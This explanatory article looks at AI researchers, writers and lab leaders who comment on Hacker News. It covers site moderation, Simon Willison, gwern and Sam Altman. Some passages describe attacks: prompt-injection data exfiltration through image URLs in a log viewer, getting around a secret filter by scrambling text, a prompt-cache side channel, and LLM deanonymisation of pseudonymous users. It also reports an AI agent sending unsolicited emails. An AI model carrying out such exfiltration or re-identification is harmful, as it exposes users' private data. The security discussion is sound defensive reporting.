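# AI researchers and writers who comment on Hacker News

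## How Hacker News works and who speaks about AI there

Hacker News (HN) is a link-sharing and discussion site for programmers. Users submit links or questions, other users vote and comment on them, and the thirty or so that rank highest make up the front page. Y Combinator, a Californian firm that invests in young technology companies, owns and pays for the site. The firm first developed it for the founders it funds, but Sam Altman, then Y Combinator's president, wrote in *Two HN Announcements* (2015) that it had become "an important institution in the tech community". Altman now runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

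People who build AI systems and people who use them both read Hacker News. When someone complains about a chatbot, the reply may come from an engineer who worked on it, the head of the company that sells it, or a writer who has spent the week testing it. How much a reader should trust that reply depends partly on how the site handles comments and partly on who wrote it.

### The path of one comment

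In June 2026, a user called Ekami posted the question "Why is the HN crowd so anti-AI?" under *Ask HN*, the site's label for questions submitted without a link. Ekami, who claimed more than twenty years as a software engineer, had been seeing posts about AI writing bad code every day for six months. Three hours after the question was posted, a user called johnfn commented on the hostility they had met when they mentioned AI. The comment was ordinary, and what surrounds it shows most of how the site works.

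A thread, which is a submission and its comments, starts on a page of the newest entries and needs votes to reach the front page. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the basic ranking formula divides a thread's points by a power of the time since submission. If that power were 2, a thread twice as old as another would need four times the points to rank equally. Ekami's question had 337 points after twenty hours. Users may not ask other people for votes, and the site penalises or bans those who do.

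Hacker News ranks threads partly by points and age, but its software also demotes "overheated discussions". *How ranking works* (2013), an attempt to reconstruct the ranking from outside, found that this penalty applied once a thread had at least 40 comments and more comments than upvotes. The published code multiplied the score by (votes/comments)², though the live site seemed to use a cube. With 30 votes and 40 comments, the cube leaves about 42% of the score, and a popular thread can suddenly drop off the front page. These numbers are thirteen years old, and the site may have changed them. This kind of penalty falls hardest on threads where people argue more than they upvote, which could easily happen when the subject is AI.

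johnfn was replying to a moderator, Daniel Gackle, who posts as dang. Replies form a tree: each one hangs from the comment it answers, and the site sorts comments by the same mix of points and time. A user's karma, roughly the upvotes on all their posts minus the downvotes, does not lift a new comment. The chief executive of an AI company therefore gets no automatic head start over a stranger, although the ranking does include some weighting by account. Users with enough karma can downvote comments, which fades the text, but nobody can downvote a direct reply to their own comment.

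A flag marks a post as breaking the guidelines or not belonging on the site. Enough flags make the post "dead", which hides it from everyone except readers who have turned on a setting called showdead. In 2015 the moderators began letting users "vouch" for a dead post, and enough vouches would restore it. At the time, flagging and vouching both required 30 karma. Two hours into Ekami's thread, a user called jonas21 reported that flags had pushed it down to page seven, then added that it was back. jonas21 suspected that a few users who hate AI could make the whole site look hostile this way.

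Moderators can overrule users and software by demoting a thread, killing a comment or turning off an unfair flag. For years dang was the site's public moderator, and in April 2025 he introduced Tom Howard (tomhow) as another in a *Tell HN* post.

A thread closes to new comments after two weeks, but the existing ones stay. The moderators try not to delete whole account histories, because that would gut the threads those accounts took part in. Old comments are also easy to retrieve. In *Profiling Hacker News users based on their comments*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) described a small tool that fetches any user's last 1,000 comments through a public data interface. He pastes them into a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) and asks for a profile. He published his own profile, which covered his income, working habits and manner in arguments, and confirmed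 that it was accurate. The public interface leaves out dead and flagged posts, however. According to a comment by dang that Willison (2024) reproduced, outside sites had been displaying them as regular posts.

### Who is behind an account

None of these steps establishes who is speaking. Users can hold an account without giving an email address. In a 2019 comment about users hounding one another with accusations, dang said he could write privately to one of the accused because the moderators had that person's address, which they lacked in other cases. The site shows new accounts in green and the names of Y Combinator founders in orange, though only other Y Combinator alumni see the orange. It has no badge for OpenAI employees. The guidelines reserve the site for "conversation between humans" and allow throwaway accounts for sensitive information.

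Users disagree about how much proof of identity a commenter should provide. In April, xpe (2026) argued that a comment history consistent with a job at OpenAI was not enough evidence when the company was worth about $800 billion and its reputation was at stake. xpe wanted cryptographic proof, perhaps a demonstration in the user's profile that they controlled a company email address, but admitted that the idea sounded "practically unappealing". Another user, saagarjha, thought this demand was excessive, saying that the person did work at OpenAI and that saagarjha could independently confirm part of what they had said. Users on the site mostly establish who they are by linking to their own website or having someone who knows them vouch for them. This works well enough for well-known people with a long record, but badly for accounts that appear during a controversy and claim inside knowledge.

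Pseudonyms now protect Hacker News users less than they used to. Lermen and Carlini (2026) reported in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that an AI agent with internet access could re-identify pseudonymous Hacker News users at high precision. For larger collections of accounts, they built a three-step method. A language model extracts details that hint at identity, a search finds candidates with similar profiles, and a model then reasons over the best candidates to rule out false matches. One of their tests linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. This does not harm official spokespeople, but employees who want to contradict them under a pseudonym may lose a good deal.

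### The owner's interest

Y Combinator also has money in the companies under discussion. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, reported that it owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, citing an unnamed source who knows several OpenAI investors. A stake that size was worth more than $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion. An offshoot, YC Research, seeded OpenAI while Altman was president of Y Combinator.

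Gruber complained that *The New Yorker* had quoted Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, on Altman's character without mentioning the firm's stake. Gruber attributed billions to Graham personally, which doesn't follow, since the stake belongs to the firm and not to one partner. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on that claim, and it also applies to Hacker News, because the site's owner has a financial interest in one of the companies discussed most there.

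Hacker News's formal separation from Y Combinator dates from September 2015, when Altman made the site an autonomous unit with "full editorial independence". Dang reported to Altman but could choose to report to Y Combinator's Board of Overseers instead. Altman wrote that he did not plan to be very involved. Y Combinator still gets job advertisements on the front page, front-page placement for its startups' launches, and the orange names.

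The moderators answer suspicion with a rule that they moderate less, not more, when a story involves Y Combinator or one of its startups. The rule came up when a news article said that Hacker News seemed to have pushed down a post critical of the firm. In olalonde's thread about that article, *The AI startup drama that's damaging Y Combinator's reputation*, dang called it "pretty much the #1 rule of HN moderation". In spring 2026, for example, software that looks for coordinated voting kept a story of this kind off the front page. According to dang, the moderators found out afterwards, merged the duplicate threads and lifted the penalty.

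Gruber's own article also reached the front page. A copy of the page on the reader site frontpage shows it with 116 points three hours after submission. That is some evidence against crude suppression, though a few stories that reached the front page reveal little about those that never did. A user called potsandpans made this objection in a reply to dang, saying that the site does not release enough data for outsiders to measure the moderators' biases. The rule also doesn't cover threads such as one about whether AI writes good code, which involves no particular startup even though the answer affects the value of many.

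### Who comments, and who reads

Some commenters are independent writers, such as Willison and the pseudonymous essayist gwern. They know what they have tested or read, often about many companies' systems, but they can't see the companies' private records. No AI company employs Willison, but he earns his living from sponsorships, advertisements and some consulting, so he benefits financially from attention.

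Lab leaders run AI labs, the companies that train large AI models. Sam Altman is the main example, though an unusual one, because he was president of Y Combinator, which owns Hacker News, before he led OpenAI. Leaders know their companies' plans and finances, and what they write can affect customers, recruits and investors.

Lab employees know more about narrower subjects, such as why a product recently changed. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, for instance, answers complaints about Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI system that reads, writes and runs code for a user). But employees benefit from calming angry customers, and their employers may not want them to discuss every cause of a problem.

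AI researchers and writers who comment on Hacker News write for a technically literate and often suspicious audience. The blogger lcamtuf (2026), in *How much of HN is AI?*, called the site the most important aggregator of geek news and also a dependable source of insults. Many readers make their living from work that coding agents now do, and one explanation in Ekami's thread for the anger at AI was fear of losing that living. A user with thirty years in the trade rejected this explanation. He wrote that losing the craft would be sad, but that he was angry because language models were replacing human reasoning and he was convinced they could not reason. Another blamed colleagues who pass on AI output they haven't properly checked and expect others to clean it up. Some users had become more favourable to AI. One former sceptic had bought a cheap subscription to play with and built a working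 on-screen piano in about an hour.

### When AI took over the front page

Zach Perkel, who directs applied AI at the firm Fractal, tried to determine when AI took over Hacker News. He collected 24,910 posts that had reached the site's top ten between January 1, 2019 and August 15, 2025. He used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to process them, according to FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*. Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025) lists 39 AI posts in the first quarter of 2019, 89 in the last quarter of 2022, 174 in the first quarter of 2023, and 337 in the third quarter of 2025, which was only half over when his data ended.

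The two summaries give different causes for the jump in early 2023. Gizmodo pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, while FAUN.dev pointed to GPT-4, a stronger model released in March. Quarterly totals can't separate the two effects well, although GPT-4 came out only about two weeks before the quarter ended.

The last figure also looks high. Perkel's collection averages about ten posts a day, or some 470 for the half-quarter, so 337 would mean that AI took around 70% of the top ten. Readers reported lower shares in the thread about his analysis, preserved on frontpage. One counted six AI stories out of thirty on a weekend, and another put the usual share at a quarter to a third. They were counting the whole front page, which may explain part of the difference. The model may also have labelled too many stories as AI, or 337 may have been a projection for the full quarter.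 AI is still clearly prominent on the site. When lcamtuf sampled the daily top five for February 2026, AI was missing on only three days.

Perkel also sorted the AI posts by attitude and found that 52% were positive over the whole period. The negative share rose from 27% in the first quarter of 2025 to 36% in the second and 42% in the third, the highest since ChatGPT appeared. Several readers objected when Perkel described one widely read essay, which questioned whether the future promoted by AI's champions was inevitable, as "pretty negative"; they found it simply fair. A 42% negative share may not be unusual for Hacker News. *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, by Dubach, classified nearly 65% of posts in a general sample as negative. Those posts averaged 35.6 points, against 28 overall. The two studies used different methods, so their percentages aren't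 exactly comparable, but they give no reason to think that AI is treated more harshly than other subjects.

### "Simply divided"

In reply to Ekami's question, dang said that the site was "simply divided" and that in any such division each side believes the site is against it. He pointed to another thread on the front page at the time, in which users described the first time generative AI had astonished them. They had used it to fix a furnace, revive a family printer and port an astronomy app from an old Nokia phone. He thought that a title can bring out one side or the other, and that society as a whole is divided about AI anyway.

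johnfn disputed the word "simply", saying that in more than ten years of showing hobby projects on the site, they had never met personal contempt until the projects involved AI. In a longer reply, dang argued that people notice posts they dislike more often than posts they agree with, and give each disliked post more weight. Even one to three such posts can leave a permanent impression of the whole site, especially when they target the reader's own work. He thought Hacker News makes this worse because everyone shares the same threads, whereas Twitter and Reddit sort people into groups. He recalled a man who had cited a vile reply as proof of how mean Hacker News was, when the reply had actually come from Twitter.

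johnfn was not quite persuaded. They had once been a zealot for TypeScript, a programming language, and criticism of it had annoyed them, but nobody had called them a bad engineer for liking it. The difference, dang answered, was that more people feel more intensely about AI.

Dang's account of perception is plausible, but it does not show that the site is balanced. If four in five comments were hostile to AI, readers who like AI would have good reason to complain, and readers who dislike it would still notice the remaining fifth. A proper test would start with a random sample of comments from AI threads. People with no strong view on AI would rate the comments for stance and personal attacks, and readers who like or dislike AI would then estimate the balance of the same sample. If dang is right, the two groups' errors should run in opposite directions and grow with the strength of their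 feelings. Varying the number of insults from none to one to three would test the claim about first impressions, which predicts that the first insult does most of the damage.

Readers' selective memory cannot explain why, in Perkel's figures, the share of posts that one model classed as negative rose by 15 percentage points between the first and third quarters of 2025. Testing johnfn's point requires a different comparison, between the rate of personal attacks in AI threads and the rate in threads about topics such as TypeScript or cryptocurrency. The count would have to include comments that users and moderators had already removed from view, and only the moderators have the full set.

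## Simon Willison and gwern as regular commenters

People refer to blog posts years later, but even good comments on Hacker News tend to get lost. In *HN*, a post that tried to preserve some favourites, the programmer Luu complained that comments "mostly disappear". Simon Willison avoids this by copying his own comments onto his blog. Most of gwern's long arguments about AI started elsewhere, and his Hacker News comments are a smaller part of his work.

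### From a comment to a blog post

In October 2025, someone on Hacker News asked how to set up a codebase to make AI coding tools more productive. Willison answered in the thread and then published his answer on his blog. His first recommendation was a good set of automated tests that the coding agent can run. One of his projects has 1,500 tests, and Claude Code runs the ones relevant to its change, then the whole set at the end. He also wanted agents to try out the software, for example by starting a web server and using the site through Playwright, a browser automation tool. He was less keen on documentation, because a model can read the code faster than a person and work out how to use it.

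Willison later added to the blog version that error messages should be detailed, because a model can do more with a failed test when it has more information about the failure.

He did the same in January 2026, when someone asked how to get agents to write decent tests. He answered that agents pick up the patterns already in a project, so the first few tests need to be clean. He often tells an agent to download one of his other projects and imitate its tests. This is easy for someone who has spent years writing tidy Python. A beginner could borrow the same public project but might not notice large amounts of duplicated setup code, the fault Willison sees most often.

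By November, Willison (2026) had tagged 47 posts on his blog "hacker-news". Some of them quote other people's comments. In one, Tom Gally, a professional translator, explained that he asks a model for ten versions of an awkward sentence and usually finds one or two that work. Willison also runs a program that checks Hacker News every hour for links to his site and records their points and comment counts, so he learns of discussions about his work within about an hour, early enough to join in.

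A blog post can then go back to Hacker News as a new submission. Willison submitted his March 2026 post on profiling users, and frontpage's copy of the thread shows 52 points after two hours. But that post started on the blog, and it isn't clear that either of his answers about coding agents went from Hacker News to the blog and back.

A drawback of republishing comments is that the replies stay on Hacker News. In September 2026, Willison commented on an article called "MCP was always a bad idea?" and republished his comment on his blog with a link to the thread. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that gives a model a list of actions, such as searching a calendar. When the model selects an action, the application sends the request to the server, which carries it out.

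Willison conceded much of the case against MCP. A coding agent with a terminal and unrestricted internet access has almost no need for it, because the agent can contact outside services directly. But he argued that MCP makes it much easier for developers of more cautious products to limit which services a model can reach, keep passwords and access keys away from it, give users a sensible way to connect new services, and log what the model did.

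This is a good reply to anyone who thinks coding agents have made MCP obsolete. It is weaker as a defence of MCP in particular, because a developer could build the same controls around ordinary web services, and Willison didn't compare how much work each approach would take. Readers can't tell from the blog alone whether anyone in the thread raised this objection.

### How large his audience is

Michael Lynch's site HN Popularity Contest ranks personal blogs by how well their posts do on Hacker News, using a list of known personal blogs that he keeps by hand to identify their posts. Willison queried Lynch's data to rank the blogs by their total points each year, and his own came first in 2023, 2024 and 2025. He is third for all time, behind Paul Graham of Y Combinator and Brian Krebs, who writes about computer security.

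His blog had already risen from 30th in 2021 to third in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, so the boom that followed its release can't explain most of the rise.

Lynch's ranking scores submitted posts, so Willison's comments don't directly raise his rank. It adds up points, which also favours people who publish a lot. A hundred posts with 50 points each count as much as ten posts with 500. The list is incomplete, especially for early years. Willison ranked 85th in 2007, but he expects many blogs from that time are still missing.

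Points and comments measure attention rather than agreement. In June 2025, Willison recommended *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, an essay by the programmer Thomas Ptacek. Its Hacker News thread drew 695 comments in two hours. Ptacek argued that some of the smartest people he knew were dismissing AI as a fad for unserious reasons. He answered the complaint that models write poor code by saying that programmers have always been responsible for the code they accept, whoever wrote it, and that reading other people's code is part of the job. He also addressed the threat to programmers' jobs. He said that open source software takes jobs too, linking to an old comment by Willison, and that programmers have always automated other people's work.

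After another hundred or so comments, Ptacek said many readers had misunderstood his aim, which was less to persuade them than to disrupt "a static, unproductive equilibrium of uninformed arguments". He thought the comments had vindicated him, though it seems that only silence would have counted against him.

### For the tools, and against some of the labs' decisions

Willison's position is about as strong as Ptacek's. Posting as simonw in late 2025, he wrote that encouraging professional programmers not to learn AI tools would be "genuinely unethical". He compared it to an accountant in 1985 who learns to use a spreadsheet and then tells colleagues to avoid getting a PC because the fad will soon pass. The comparison is vivid, but it relies on our knowing that spreadsheets succeeded, and his critics dispute whether AI tools will.

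Around the same time, Willison got into an argument about Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go. Pike had reacted furiously to an unsolicited thank-you email from an AI agent. The agent belonged to AI Village, a project that gives agents email accounts and open-ended goals, in this case to perform random acts of kindness. Willison used Claude Code to investigate what had happened in less than fifteen minutes.

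One user called this selfish because Willison had responded to Pike's anger by using the technology Pike was angry about. Willison agreed with Pike that such emails are extremely rude, but he didn't think all of generative AI deserved Pike's abuse. He admitted that his investigation was deliberately provocative and "a bit of a dick move". He expected people to like or hate it depending on how they already felt about AI, much as dang had said of the site's divided audience.

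Another user read the transcript of the investigation and thought Claude Code had only replaced a couple of basic text searches and perhaps ten minutes of formatting, and had made several mistakes along the way. Willison joked that the hardest problem in computer science was finding an example that would impress an AI cynic, then offered another one, a JavaScript interpreter that Claude Code had built while he gave it instructions from his phone. The second example was much more ambitious, but it didn't answer the criticism of the first. To Willison's credit, he had published the transcript, without which the user couldn't have found the mistakes.

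Adam Binksmith of AI Village told Willison on Twitter that the team had instructed its agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, and Willison copied the whole message to Hacker News. Binksmith said the team did this because of Pike's bad experience and because the public reaction was more negative than they had predicted. Willison's post was part of that reaction, but Pike's anger probably mattered more.

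Willison is harder on the labs when the subject is security. Around January 2026, Willison (simonw) criticised OpenAI over a tool that developers use to read logs of a model's output. The tool displayed images from web addresses in that output. An attacker who could influence the output could add an image address containing private data, and the tool would send that data to the attacker's server when it loaded the image. Someone had reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security problems, but the reviewers closed the report as "not applicable". Willison wrote that the people making these decisions didn't understand the consequences. Another user replied that a similar report about a different OpenAI product had been closed the same way in December. Neither of them knew whether OpenAI's staff had seen the reports.

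Willison treats small developers the same way. One had built a tool that recognises passwords by their format and blocks a coding agent from sending them out. Willison pointed out that an attacker could tell the agent to scramble the letters first. The developer accepted this but thought such attacks weren't a routine threat for most projects.

Willison has worried for years about prompt injection, a term he coined for attacks that hide instructions in text a model will read. According to the profile Claude wrote from his comments, by March 2026 he had spent more than two years predicting a headline-grabbing attack "in the next six months". He acknowledged that his prediction kept failing to come true, but still thought the danger was real.

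On other subjects he defends the industry. He was confident that most labs don't sell access to their models for less than it costs to run them, though outsiders can't check this against the companies' accounts. Another user indirectly supported the claim by noting that Amazon rents out other companies' models and has little reason to lose money on them. Willison also called the water use of data centres "mostly not a real issue", and linked to town governments whose water systems Amazon and Google had helped pay for. A user replied that many places have no water to spare, even if a company pays for the pipes.

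### Pelicans and other pictures

Willison's best-known test of a new model, which he has called "my stupid pelican benchmark", is to ask for an SVG picture of a pelican riding a bicycle. SVG describes shapes in text, so the model must place the wings and wheels by writing coordinates. Anyone can judge the result at a glance, but it is only one drawing, a lab could train a model to do it well, and a good pelican doesn't show that a model can do unrelated work such as repairing a database.

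Willison varies the animal and vehicle he asks models to draw. When a user suggested a kākāpō (a flightless New Zealand parrot) on a bicycle, he said he usually asks for a skateboard, because kākāpō have "dumpy little legs". Varying the request is a rough way to find out whether a model has learned to draw in general or only to draw pelicans.

He also uses his pictures to answer small technical questions. In November 2026, another user's comment convinced him to test whether a model could produce 3D graphics without the popular library Three.js. Claude Opus 5.5 had used the library to make a Fabergé egg with a sea-slug theme, and he asked it to rewrite the egg without Three.js. The new version worked, though it grew from 77 to 98 kilobytes and looked slightly different, for reasons he didn't fully understand. He posted both eggs and the transcript.

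### What a thousand comments reveal

When Willison asked Claude to profile him from his last 1,000 comments, he used a private mode so that the model would be less likely to identify him as the reader and flatter him. He thought Claude had probably inferred his name from his many links to his own site. It had not named any of the other people he profiled. He mainly uses these profiles to check whether someone he is arguing with has a history of arguing in bad faith.

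Readers found two problems with the demonstration. The user janalsncm pointed out that Claude knows who Willison is even without web search, so some of the profile could have come from its training. Willison replied that Claude was unlikely to have picked up his fondness for kākāpō in training. Another user, Forgeties79, noticed that Claude had taken Willison's habit of writing "two things can be true at the same time" as a sign of nuanced views, when people mostly use the phrase as an insult. Willison agreed that he usually means it combatively. He had approved the profile without noticing this mistake, and people are probably bad at spotting mistakes that flatter them.

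Others tried the method on themselves. johnfn, who had complained about contempt for AI projects in Ekami's thread, learned that they were among the site's most vocal AI optimists and apologised to everyone for sounding annoying. tamimio got an accurate description of their online persona, but said they rarely brought up its favourite subject offline.

alexpotato had done this kind of work by hand in the early 2000s, for a firm that investigated people who talked up shares on Yahoo message boards in order to sell them. A remark about a baseball team, a walk on a particular road and a fire at a local station could place someone in a neighbourhood of Chicago. Commercial databases and posting times then narrowed the list to fewer than twenty people. As Retr0id said, nobody used to read thousands of your comments unless you had really upset them, and a model now does it in seconds.

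When people post under their own names, an employer or opponent can find what they have said about politics, health or former colleagues without first having to identify them, and stego-tech worried that interviewers could use this to learn things the law forbids them to ask. Willison has less to fear than most, because he works for himself and a public record helps his reputation.

### The complaint that he promotes AI

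The same record is relevant to whether Willison is a salesman for AI. One user in the profiling thread mocked his blog for being about AI no matter the subject. Claude's profile called him "the leading evangelist" for programming with coding agents, and he did not object.

Some people suspect that AI companies pay Willison. He often points out that none of them employs him, and he keeps a public page of disclosures. He has also said that he was on Anthropic's $200-a-month plan, and he sells a monthly digest of AI news to sponsors for $10 a month. None of this suggests that a lab has bought his opinions. He still depends on attention, though, even when he attacks the labs' security, because alarming news about AI attracts readers too.

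### gwern and the scaling hypothesis

gwern is best known for defending the scaling hypothesis, the claim that making neural networks larger, with more data and computation, is enough to yield much more general abilities. He did so at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on his own website about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2, its predecessor, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions.

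A language model like GPT-3 trains by predicting the next piece of text. It learns the easy things first, such as which letters are common and which words exist. The mistakes that remain are rarer and harder to fix. To predict that ice cream in a freezer will freeze rather than melt, a model needs to have learned something about the world. A model can memorise thousands of sums, but the internet contains too many to memorise, so a large enough model does better by learning to add.

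The prediction error of models like GPT-3 fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.048, where C is the amount of computation used in training. Ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 10%, and a thousand times as much cuts it by about 28%. The formula doesn't predict which abilities a lower error will bring. gwern asked what a further improvement of about 30% would bring, and said he didn't know and knew of nobody who did.

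*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which he first posted on Reddit in 2022, describes how researchers' attitude to GPT-3 changed. In his telling, they first met it with silence or scorn, and the consensus was that the paper was disappointing because its authors had spent so much for modest gains on standard tests. Half a year later, the paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying they had predicted the result all along. By 2022, they found it too obvious to be interesting.

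gwern is hardly a neutral witness, and he offers little evidence of how many researchers held each view. But he admits that GPT-3's success surprised him as well, and that he was once highly sceptical of scaling. He has also gone back to mark his own errors. In 2022 he expected the largest companies to be too frightened of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and he later called this his most important wrong prediction, because ChatGPT had panicked them into doing it.

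### gwern's own comments

Most of gwern's comments on Hacker News are short technical remarks, and readers treat them much like anyone else's. In December 2025 he returned to scaling in a thread about the American weather agency, *NOAA deploys new generation of AI-driven global weather models*. He argued that people overlook the largest efficiency gains from AI because they come on tasks that nobody could do at all before. His example was the n-gram model, an older method that predicts the next word by counting which words have followed the previous few. In theory a big enough n-gram model could write code as well as Claude Code, but he reckoned that a computer made from the entire earth would be far too small to run it.

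A user called inciampati replied that size was not the only obstacle, because an n-gram model can't generalise and would need a collection of all the code that anyone might ever want. kingkawn joked that with infinite energy saved, the world could drop its carbon markets. The weakness behind the joke is real, since using less energy than a method nobody would have used doesn't reduce actual energy use.

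gwern was harsher about a method for removing overused phrases from AI writing. He called it "patching symptoms rather than treating the disease". The disease he meant was mode collapse, which gwern's *Generative AI mode collapse* describes as the loss of variety in a model's output after companies train it to give answers that people prefer. A defender of the method replied that it dealt with the part of the problem that researchers can measure, and that this part was still worth fixing. gwern disagreed, because the phrases help people to recognise AI writing and to notice that something deeper is wrong. Another reader was sad to see "one of my idols" being a hater, and a third thought the criticism was valid and useful.

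Readers also correct gwern. AI companies often store a model's work on the beginning of a prompt so that later prompts with the same beginning get faster answers. If customers shared this store, gwern argued, an attacker could recover someone else's prompt one small piece at a time by watching for fast answers. A user pointed out that this works only if the company stores a separate entry after every piece. If it stores only the finished text, the attacker gets no signal until they have guessed all of it. Another user accepted the correction and added that Anthropic stores prompts in larger blocks, roughly a message at a time, and keeps each customer's prompts separate.

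## Sam Altman's comments and the launch of OpenAI

Sam Altman became president of Y Combinator in 2014 and helped found OpenAI in December 2015 while still in that job. He left Y Combinator in 2019 to run OpenAI. He posts on Hacker News as sama, and he commented there both before and after OpenAI became famous. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, posts as gdb.

### The announcement in 2015

The thread "Introducing OpenAI" reached the front page on December 11, 2015. It had 1,107 points and 376 comments, according to *HN Time Capsule* (2025), a collection of old front pages by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The next most popular thread that day had 344 points and was about the same news. Its title mentioned Y Combinator, which owned Hacker News: "How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers from Taking Over".

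OpenAI began as a nonprofit that would encourage its researchers to publish their work and promised to share any patents with the world. At least one reader wondered whether "AI for everyone" would be a good thing. In later threads, readers mostly worried that OpenAI was no longer offering its AI to everyone.

### A comment that changed an essay

Before OpenAI had much to sell, Altman commented on Hacker News mainly about startups and his own writing. In one thread about his essay of advice on success, a user complained that such lists are always the same and do little for people who grew up in bad circumstances. Altman replied that he would not be where he was if he hadn't been "born incredibly lucky", and that he was excited about basic income because it would free more people to take risks. A reader asked him to say this in the essay too, and he added it as a footnote.

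Another reader begged Altman to comment more often. The reader thought Y Combinator's expansion into China was probably reasonable, but was disappointed that the firm, like any big company, stayed silent when people criticised it. Someone replied that perhaps everyone should get off Hacker News and do their jobs, as Altman hopefully was.

### Capped profit

In March 2019, OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a company it described as a hybrid of a for-profit and a nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a limited return, and anything beyond the limit would go to the original nonprofit. Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) reported that the limit for the first funders was 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion.

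In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the machine learning researcher Irpan (2020) found that reactions ranged from "yeah makes sense" to disbelief. He summarised OpenAI's argument that it needed a lot of computing power and talent, which cost more than donors had given. OpenAI also expected to create far more value than it would owe its investors, in which case the nonprofit would collect most of the money. If OpenAI became a very successful company but returned only 50 times the investment, the cap on investors' returns would make no difference.

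Readers were still arguing about this in June 2020, when OpenAI launched an API, a paid service that lets other companies' programs send text to its models and get text back. One user wrote that a nonprofit needs sponsors, not investors, because investors expect the largest possible profit. Someone from OpenAI replied that OpenAI LP had a fiduciary duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the company's mission. A reply to that comment read, "Mind changed. Keep leading the way!"

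The argument ended unusually quickly for Hacker News, and it probably shouldn't have. The strength of a duty to a charter depends on who can enforce it, which the reply left out. Another user made roughly this point when they asked why anyone should trust the charter if OpenAI kept changing its structure. OpenAI dropped the profit cap in 2025.

The API also revived an argument about the company's name. One reader said the service would be open only if they could run it on their own machines. A defender replied that hardly anyone had the hardware to run a model that large. That is a fair point about GPT-3, but the hardware requirement would not stop a university or a rival company from using it.

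One reader raised the more awkward question of safety. OpenAI had at first held back GPT-2 because people might misuse it, but now it was selling access to a much better model. The reader asked whether there was no longer any point at which a model became too dangerous. Another quoted OpenAI's promise to cut off customers who used the API for harassment, deception or spam. The first reader had doubts about this answer too, because OpenAI would have to watch all its customers or wait for someone to report them. But a company that gives its model away can't do either. Some readers wanted OpenAI to be more open and others wanted it to be more careful, and the API mostly satisfied those who wanted more care.

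### "The distance from here to AGI"

In the same thread, a user forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, was less than three years away "in text". The user expected to be able to give a model any written command and get a useful written result. A sceptic replied with a sentence about taking a water bottle out of a backpack "so that it would be" either lighter or handy. A reader needs some basic physics to know whether "it" is the bottle or the backpack, and the sceptic said no amount of statistics about words could supply that. Another doubter set a calendar reminder to check the forecast in three years.

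Around the same time, Altman took a position between these two. He wrote that "people should be impressed, but also recognize the distance from here to AGI". He said the model had some surprising abilities but was also "clearly missing something fundamental relative to human understanding". In another comment, he said it was debatable whether the model understood anything, but that it was clearly learning something.

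Altman wouldn't give a date for AGI, because it is hard to define and nobody knew which pieces were missing. Given this uncertainty, he thought the responsible thing was to treat near-term AGI as a real possibility and prepare for it. He was more confident that the coming years would bring very powerful tools that changed a great deal without being AGI, and he looked forward to them.

One reader thought the word "distance" was deceptive. GPT-3 might be very far from AGI in ability, but that was a poor guide to how many years the rest would take. The chatbots on AOL's old messaging service were so far from GPT-3 in ability that anyone would have guessed the gap would take much longer than ten years to close. This is a good objection to people who were reassured by Altman's comment, though Altman had declined to estimate the distance in years. As of late 2026, AI agents can finish a day's programming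 on their own and models have solved famous problems in mathematics, so his advice to prepare looks sound and the distance looks shorter than his wording suggested.

In the harshest reply, a commenter asked Altman why he was trying to build AGI at all, claiming that anyone who had thought seriously about AGI put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 20% or more. People in the commenter's discussion groups now compared building it to keeping a stockpile of nuclear warheads in your basement without being sure that they won't go off as soon as you finish them. According to the commenter, nobody knew how to control an AGI, the risk was credible though its size was unknown, and everyone knew who was doing the work. The commenter asked why the government, which would arrest the person with the warheads, shouldn't also arrest the AI developers for crimes against humanity.

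The 20% was hardly a consensus, and the writer undercut it a few lines later by saying that nobody knew the chance. But the argument doesn't depend on the number, since even a 2% chance of extinction would be an extraordinary risk for a private company to impose on everyone else. The comparison to a warhead in a basement is weaker on the benefits, because the warhead has none, whereas Altman expected AI to be useful long before it was dangerous.

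Altman doesn't seem to have answered, though this isn't certain because copies of the exchange leave out the commenters' names. None of the replies was written on OpenAI's behalf. One commenter said that if the United States didn't build AGI, China or another country would. Another wanted international treaties and found some hope in the world's apparent ban on human cloning, but lost that hope when they remembered how America was handling the coronavirus.

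Altman has since become much less cautious about how far away advanced AI is. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about "the next thing" after superintelligent AI.

### Two one-liners

Altman's later comments on Hacker News are very short. In one, he wrote "AI FTW!" (for the win), asked dang not to ban him for a low-quality comment, and promised not to make a habit of it. His next comment, about 611 days later, was "we make a little money on it!" A reader welcomed him back and asked how OpenAI made the money.

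The reader linked to the earlier comment. Hacker News numbers its posts in order, and the number in the link dates that comment to mid-2021, which puts the remark about money in early 2023. OpenAI began selling developers access to the model behind ChatGPT that March, at a low price, so "it" was probably that service. The remark slightly supports Willison's later view that labs don't sell access at a loss, but the person who made it gave no figures and had much to gain if people believed it.

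In February 2026 the remark was still the newest in Altman's list of comments, so he appears to have stopped posting about three years earlier. He may have been busy. Once OpenAI was famous, a casual comment about its profits could also reach a newspaper or an investor, and a long answer about extinction would have been even riskier.

### Brockman and the smaller questions

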